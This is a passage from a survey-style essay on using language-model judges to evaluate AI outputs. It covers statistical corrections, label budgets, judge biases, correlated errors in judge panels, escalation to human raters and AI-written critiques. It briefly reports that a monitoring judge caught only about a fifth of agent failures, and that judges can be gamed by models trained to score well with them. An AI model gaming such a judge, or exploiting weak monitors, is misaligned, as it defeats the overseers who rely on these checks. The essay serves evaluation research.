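They then estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using 41 to 49 votes per pair as labels. The tuned correction gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost uninformative. For some pairs, the intervals from proxy scores alone missed the true rate every time.

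That comparison favours the tuned correction, but it is weak evidence that the judges are useful. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, 41 to 49 votes without a judge would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were in some cases barely better than chance at predicting what users preferred.

Reusing labels also requires the judge to make the same mistakes on every model, and it may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge at chance level scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemma 4 31B judged answers to hard multiple-choice questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, its J was 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.18 and 0.53. Favouritism within the Gemma family doesn't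 seem to explain the biology gap, because Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar one.

When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both, he got a confident but wrong estimate in biology that ranked the better model as the worse one. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing any labels. That is sensible, but it removes much of the saving from reusing labels.

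No correction can recover the true failure rate from a judge that misses every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions in conversation. It caught about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, the corrected failure rate is the reported rate divided by the judge's sensitivity, so the corrected rate for that batch would still be zero. Only human labels could then put a limit on the true rate.

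### How many outputs should people label?

An evaluator can work out the number of labels in advance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as two-stage sampling, in which the judge rates every output and people then rate a random subset. If a study without a judge would need m human labels, a study whose judge rates N outputs needs

m(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²m/N).

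In Kim's example, m is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. If the evaluator can collect 100 human ratings, 400 AI ratings are enough. But no number of AI ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed below m(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

The main risk is a wrong value for ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the pilot suggested 0.7 and the truth were 0.5, those 65 ratings would be worth about 126 instead of 200, and the study might miss the difference it was meant to detect. An evaluator can reduce this risk by planning with a cautiously low value of ρ².

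Cost matters as well as precision. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the share of outputs that should go to the expensive rater when labels and proxy scores draw on the same budget:

√( (proxy cost / label cost) × E / (V − E) ).

Here E is the average squared difference between proxy and label, and V is the variance of the labels. For pass-or-fail scores, E is the rate of disagreement. Suppose the judge from the worked example, with E = 0.094 and V = 0.16, costs 10 cents per score, and a label costs GDPval's $86. People should then label about 4% of the outputs. As E approaches V, the share rises to 100%, at which point the evaluator should drop the judge and spend the whole budget on labels.

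### Which outputs should people label?

Choosing outputs uniformly at random is safe, but it wastes labels on outputs that the judge almost always gets right. An evaluator can instead give each output its own chance of going to a human grader and weight each correction by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If an output had a one-in-ten chance, the difference between its human label and its proxy score counts ten times.

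Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the best chance of having a person label an output is proportional to the judge's expected error on that output (strictly, the square root of its expected squared error). People should label every output whose expected error is above a certain threshold. On Chatbot Arena replies, this policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate one model's win rate over another with a typical error of five percentage points.

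That result may not hold for human raters, who may be harder to predict. The "expensive" rater in the experiment was an AI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict its verdicts. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, choosing outputs for human labelling by the judge's expected error was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The judge's confidence varied too little and was a poor guide to where the judge was wrong. Choosing outputs by the judge's actual errors would have worked much better, so better estimates of a judge's uncertainty could save a good deal of labelling.

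Sorting outputs into groups is a simpler alternative. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches the precision of 200 human labels uses 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A badly chosen split needs 195. But compared with labelling both groups at the same rate, the best split saves only up to 12.9% when the judge is excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, and barely 2% when the gap is moderate.

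The choice of which outputs people label also matters when the aim is to test the judge itself. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and compares the judge with other AI judges on each. People then label only the subset whose result is closest to that for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, the estimates had 18.7% less error than estimates from random subsets, and reaching a given accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. On one medical dataset, this saved up to $1,042.

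Unell and colleagues gave up unbiasedness to do better than random choice, arguing that an unbiased estimate from very few labels may be too noisy to use. Their method relies on the AI judges differing from one another in roughly the way they differ from people. If the judges share a blind spot, the chosen subset could look representative but fail to reveal it. The method beat random choice in 84% of comparisons on estimation error, but in only 65% of comparisons on whether a judge was good enough to deploy.

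An evaluator who ranks models by head-to-head votes may want to use the votes so far to choose the next pair to compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most corrections assume this choice doesn't depend on earlier votes, and extends the method to cases where it does.

### When the savings exceed a factor of two

With a random sample, a judge saves more than half the human labels only if its correlation with those labels is above about 0.71. To do that, it must be more accurate than the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues showed that the factor can be at most 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and at most 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A real judge may fall well short of these limits. The judge in the worked example makes just under half as many errors as the model, but its factor is only 1.96.

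A strong model judging a much weaker one can meet the condition, which is useful to a company that wants to deploy a cheap model. So can a specialised evaluator trained on plentiful data, or any judge whose task is much easier than the work it is judging. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 one such easy task, deciding whether two items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87% of the similar ones and 97% of the others, which gives a correlation of 0.85 and a factor of about 3.6. The researchers then used these error rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout.

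## Can AI judges stand in for people?

The corrections in the previous section need some human labels. Many evaluators collect none and report an AI judge's scores uncorrected, which is safe only if the judge reaches much the same verdicts as qualified people would. That agreement depends on the task, on what the judge receives besides the output, and on which mistakes matter.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

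An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a question, an output and grading instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three designs that evaluators still use. In *single-answer grading*, the judge scores one output, for example from 1 to 10. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *reference-guided grading*, the prompt also contains a correct answer.

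Comparing every pair of models takes 15 comparisons per question for 6 models and 190 for 20. Scoring each answer on its own takes fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

Many evaluators add a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the task does more than anything else to bring automatic grades close to human ones. But when attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality, pairwise comparison recovered the order better than rubric scores did.

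All of these judges work only from the text in the prompt, so they can't find out whether a program runs or whether an AI agent really saved the file it claims to have saved. An *agentic judge* can run its own checks. It chooses one, such as running the code or looking up a document, adds the result to its notes, and continues until it has enough evidence for a verdict.

So far, the extra work hasn't consistently made agentic judges more accurate than ordinary ones. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five agentic judges with three ordinary ones trained to reason before deciding. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary one 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges did worse than all three ordinary ones. On JudgeBench, an ordinary judge scored highest, by a point. Both tests consist of fixed pairs of texts, which leave a judge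 little to investigate, so they are a poor guide to how well agentic judges check the work of other agents.

### What MT-Bench found

The claim that AI judges match people goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer the questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

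The 85% excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed it. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

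Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave the same test to 21 newer judges as part of a study with about 541,000 judgements. With ties excluded, they agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time, so the best judges of early 2026 did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Norman and colleagues argue that such percentages flatter the judges, and prefer *Cohen's κ*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

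κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The 85% agreement on MT-Bench reportedly corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48 once chance agreement is corrected for. Chance explains only part of the drop, since 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70 if two verdicts were equally likely. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement is 66% and chance agreement is about 33%, which gives a κ of 0.49.

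Newer AI judges are much better than older ones on questions with right answers. In JudgeBench, a judge picks which of two answers is objectively correct. GPT-4o, released in 2024, picked correctly 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, did so 96% of the time. The same two judges scored less than two points apart on MT-Bench, which measures how often a judge agrees with people about which chatbot reply is better. People disagree with each other too much about this for MT-Bench to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. A judge's rank on one test is also a poor predictor of its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

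### Order, length and authorship

A judge has *position bias* if it tends to favour an answer because of the answer's position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by showing judges pairs of very similar answers from the same model, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude did so 24% of the time.

Position bias now varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% when judges saw every pair in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Flash and Qwen were also among the most repeatable judges. Repeatability is weak evidence of quality because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

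Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4 points on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) used it to compare pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the layout of the prompt can reverse position bias. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. Judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning usually moved the preference from the second summary to the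 first. The summaries were all close paraphrases of one another, and Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the cost and doesn't always help. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading pairs. Zarei and colleagues did better by allowing the verdict "equal" and having the judge assess each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these steps cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

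A verdict that changes with the order of the answers is also a sign that the judge may be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's answer key on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is no better than chance. An evaluator with only a few human labels could reasonably use them on the pairs where the verdict changes.

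AI judges can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times with the judges' random sampling turned off, and some verdicts still changed between runs. The overall winner was the same every time, so this is a bigger problem when relying on single verdicts than when averaging them.

The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is harder to reconcile. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But in the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. After Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer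 one still won 57%.

A longer summary may be better because it contains more, and the Guardian study had no human labels to check this. *Judging the Judges* avoided this problem by padding answers with filler. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the padded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was neutral. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular judge and prompt for length bias, and can't assume its direction.

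*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, has been the hardest of these biases to establish. GPT-4 picked its own answers about 10% more often than human judges picked them, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. A model may also favour its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's marks for its own answers with trusted marks for the same answers. Judges also make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts a judge as biased only to the extent that it favours its own wrong answers more than equally wrong answers from a similar model.

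With controls like these, self-preference can disappear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no right answer and found no self-preference when the judges didn't know who had produced what. But judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding authorship is easy but may not be enough, since earlier research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own developer, including when they grade against a rubric.

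### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble telling whether someone else has solved it. Judges also fail on problems they can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve each problem in a separate conversation, then putting that solution in the grading prompt as a reference, reduced them to 3.

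Giving an AI judge a reference answer can introduce new errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to pass wrong answers, while judges that rely on one tend to reject correct answers that it leaves out.

Even a very capable judge can't detect a contradiction with a document it hasn't received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot.

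Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source material. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They scored each judge on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad outputs it flags and the share of good ones it doesn't, so random guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source material, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Paying for a more expensive judge therefore improved accuracy by about 2 points at most, far less than the roughly 20 points gained by providing the source material.

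Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source could still find 98% of the errors they could find with all of it. When many answers were acceptable, a correct reference could not replace the source. For news summaries, a judge with only a reference summary did no better than one with neither the reference nor the article, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Most of the team's numerical predictions failed, so the measurements are better supported than the theory behind them.

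### Trained judges age

Some developers train a small model specifically to judge, because it can match a larger one at a lower price. The small model learns from the answers of models available at the time, so it may not have seen the kinds of mistakes that newer models make.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with competition mathematics. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They then trained three models as judges on the weaker group's answers, using three methods for each.

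All nine judges were less accurate on answers from the stronger group, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, so ageing may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner comparison is between judges trained on old answers and judges trained on new ones, with both tested on the same new answers. Training on the new answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and the retrained judges remained about as good on the old answers.

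Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, in one case by 10 points, so a test on familiar questions will overstate how well a trained judge performs in use. Retraining a judge requires new verdicts. Here they came from an answer key, but without one they would have to come from people or another model.

### Forty-seven experts and one AI judge

Most of these studies use tasks with right answers or ask ordinary users what they prefer. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on work that needs professional judgement. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had handled, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered, and two experts independently graded every answer without knowing which model had written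 it. Grading took each expert about five hours per question, or more than 4,000 hours in all.

DeepSeek v4-Pro then did the same grading. Arnal and colleagues compared how different graders ordered the six answers to each question, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The τ was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings and 0.47 between the AI judge's ranking and an individual expert's. By this measure, the judge predicted an expert's ranking better than another expert did.

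The average scores are evidence against replacing people with the judge. Rubric scores run from 1 to 5, and the checklist columns show the share of points covered.

| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, AI judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
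| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but on the rubric it overrated the best and underrated the worst. A plausible explanation for its high correlation with the experts is that it is consistent. Individual experts vary a lot from question to question, so a grader that stays close to the typical order will agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. Arnal and colleagues attribute the correlation to the exaggerated differences between models, but that seems unlikely because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the answers, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

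The AI judge would therefore have been good enough for ranking these six models, but misleading about how large the gaps between them are or whether a model meets a fixed professional standard. Expert labels for two models would have corrected most of this distortion, because a straight line through the rubric scores of the best and worst models predicts the experts' averages for the other four to within 0.16 points. Arnal and colleagues tested only one AI judge, and another might distort the scores differently.

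### Does a panel help?

AI judges don't make their mistakes independently. They learn from similar data by similar methods and tend to be wrong on the same items, which limits how much a majority vote among several judges can make up for the unreliability of one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a larger group is more likely to be right in a majority vote, and a large enough group is almost certain to be, provided that voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently.

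The number of *effective votes* expresses the loss. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. A third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each and took the majority of 100 human labels per item as ground truth. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

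9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so any number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The first five are already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The fifth column of the table gives the accuracy that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would reach if they voted independently.

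| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (predicted) | Best stable weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 92.7% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three. Replacing the majority vote with more sophisticated methods hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires human labels, and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without human labels. The better of the two closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which weighted judges by how their errors correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain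 majority vote on AlphaNLI.

All nine judges also agreed on 319 of the MNLI items but were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented. An evaluator could send those items to people, but some of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

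Pairs of judges from different developers had an average error correlation only about 0.05 lower than pairs from the same developer. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy.

Ambiguous items probably account for some of the correlation, but not most of it. On such items, judges that share a reasonable minority view all count as wrong. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and it was worth even fewer on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed.

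Comparing panels with the best judge is also a little unfair, since an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Kohli notes that the 2024 study by Verga and colleagues that popularised panels made this easier comparison. A panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of picking a bad judge when there are no labels, but an evaluator with enough labels to identify the best judge can usually use it alone and save the cost of the other eight.

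### How many people is a panel worth?

Kohli's count treats all wrong verdicts alike. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. Judges that pick the second or third label are equally wrong by this count, even though three times as many people chose the second as the third. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) therefore measured a panel of 32 recent models in three ways.

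| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting verdicts as right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People needed to match human opinion as closely as the panel does | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People needed to produce errors as varied as the panel's | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

By the first measure, 32 judges are worth no more than Kohli's nine. The second measure compares how the panel's votes split with how 100 people's votes split. On MNLI, the panel's split was about as accurate as the split among two or three people picked at random, and Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 2.4 people. The third measures only variety, so a panel that is wrong in many different ways can still score high.

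The first measure suits an evaluator who wants one verdict per item, while the second suits one who wants to know how divided people would be. For the second purpose, the evaluator should expect 32 AI judges to be a worse guide than a handful of people.

Choosing a panel's members carefully helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and looked for the best panel they could make by replacing at most two. In all eight cases they tried, they found a panel that was 25% to 56% more varied than the original and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. These panels replaced judges in the top six with mediocre ones, ranked 15th to 32nd. The strongest judges make so many of the same mistakes that adding a second or third one helps little.

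The gain in accuracy may be partly luck. On 1,000 items it is 1 to 11 more correct verdicts, and Li and colleagues chose the panel from thousands of candidates using the same items they tested it on. The gain in variety is too large to dismiss as luck, but a panel chosen this way still needs to be tested on new items. Choosing the panel also required human labels.

### When is a judge good enough?

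AI judges are most dependable when the differences between models are large. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 almost always agreed with people when one model was far better, and the EuroExec judge ranked six well-separated models correctly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using judges for a first screening before human evaluation, and for rerunning a large set of tests after each change to a system. Much of a judge's bias cancels out in these reruns if the outputs before and after the change are similar. Judges are least dependable for deciding between two leading models, certifying that a system meets a fixed standard, and settling a single important case.

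An AI judge may do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so published agreement figures can't establish that it is good enough for a new task. The evaluator has to collect human labels for a random sample of outputs from the task itself. Ideally, two people label each output, so that the judge's agreement with people can be compared with their agreement with each other. A sample of 200 labelled outputs is enough to measure an agreement rate of 85% to within about 5 points either way.

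Two hundred labels may not be enough to measure how many failures the judge catches. If one output in ten is bad, only about 20 of the labeled outputs will be bad, and a judge that caught 14 of those could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The evaluator also has to repeat the test when the judge or the models change, and should assume that the result won't hold once developers train models to score well with the judge (discussed in a later section). *SoK* found no rubric judge that withstands deliberate manipulation.

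*Beyond Case Law* (2026) is one test that supports using an AI judge. It used one to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with an official answer for each question. Two people graded the same answers and agreed closely with each other. The judge agreed with the human grades 88.3% of the time. It wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers, often because they were correct but vague, and wrongly passed only 0.9%.

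Used alone, this judge would report a score of 62.1% for a model whose true score is 72.0%. But its correlation with the human grades is about 0.76, so with the tuned correction each human label could be worth up to 2.3 labels without the judge. Most of its errors are good answers that it failed. Nearly 99% of the answers it passed were good, but so were 28% of those it failed. If people rechecked only the failures, they would read 38% of the answers, and fewer than one verdict in a hundred would still be wrong.

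## Can people judge better with AI help?

In *human-in-the-loop assessment*, people give some of the verdicts, often with AI help or only on selected outputs. In one simple form, people recheck only the answers that an AI judge marked as failing. An AI system can also send people the cases it is unsure about, write a critique for them to read before they decide, or argue both sides of a question for them.

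A human-AI team has to do better than its better member would alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*, and it isn't the usual result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to that summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both members when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Still, evaluating an output means making a decision, and AI is often the better judge, so a team could easily do worse at evaluation than the AI alone.

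### Sending people the uncertain cases

In *escalation*, a judge gives verdicts on the outputs it is confident about and passes the rest on. Escalation is meant to make each verdict reliable, whereas choosing which outputs to label, as in an earlier section, improves the estimate of an average.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that a judge agrees with people at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

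1. People label a few hundred pairs of answers, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair.
2. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
3. The evaluator lowers the threshold in small steps and stops just before that limit exceeds 10%.
4. On new pairs, the judge's verdict counts only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, nobody gets a verdict from the system.

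The method gives few verdicts if the judge's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy well. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident, so they ran the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. This makes confidence low when the simulated people disagree. For GPT-4, the change reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

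In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled pairs to set the thresholds for three AI judges, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and reached 90% agreement with human labels in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never reached 90% when it judged every pair. People could judge the other 44%, but Jung and colleagues didn't test this. The guarantee of agreement applies only to pairs similar to the labelled ones.

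In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web. Both the fact-checker and people recruited online rated 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini, with careful human labels as ground truth. The fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched the most common one.

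| Who gave the verdicts | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 with the help of AI-selected evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They took over 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those, so escalation raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8). Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for escalation using the same ratings they scored it on, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

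Confident mistakes go uncorrected when people review only the uncertain cases. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. No one would have reviewed the other 125, so even perfect human raters would have raised the combined accuracy to just 93.5%. An evaluator who uses escalation should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

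### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show the human raters. Nine groups received different parts of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth worked without help. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with this evidence did about as well as those without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

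Raters who saw the evidence along with the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, and overall the help made no clear difference.

Showing raters evidence no longer helped in a later round, when unaided raters had improved with practice from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. By then, raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, did worse than unaided raters. The 91.3% in the table comes from a round in between, so practice may partly explain why it is higher than the 89.3%. Evaluators who give raters an AI assistant therefore need to keep comparing them with unaided raters.

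People can trust AI advice far too much. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered questions designed so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, people withheld judgement 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people without AI.

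Fluent writing may add to the problem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people judge experts partly by their tone and confidence. But a language model can write confidently whether or not it is right.

### Reading a critique before deciding

A critique gives the reviewer specific claims to check. The best-known test is from 2024, when McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in computer code. They trained it in four steps:

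1. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the code, with each comment attached to a quoted passage.
3. The programmers, who knew where the bugs were, rated the critiques.
4. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that it would rate highly.

People using CriticGPT started with its critique, then deleted, edited or added comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and writing a critique took them about 50 minutes.

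People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as those CriticGPT wrote by itself, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. So the reviewers helped mainly by removing false claims rather than by finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed. People working alone made the fewest false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers substantially lowered the rating for 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much a critique helps a reviewer, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique, and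 there was no ground truth to check their judgments against.

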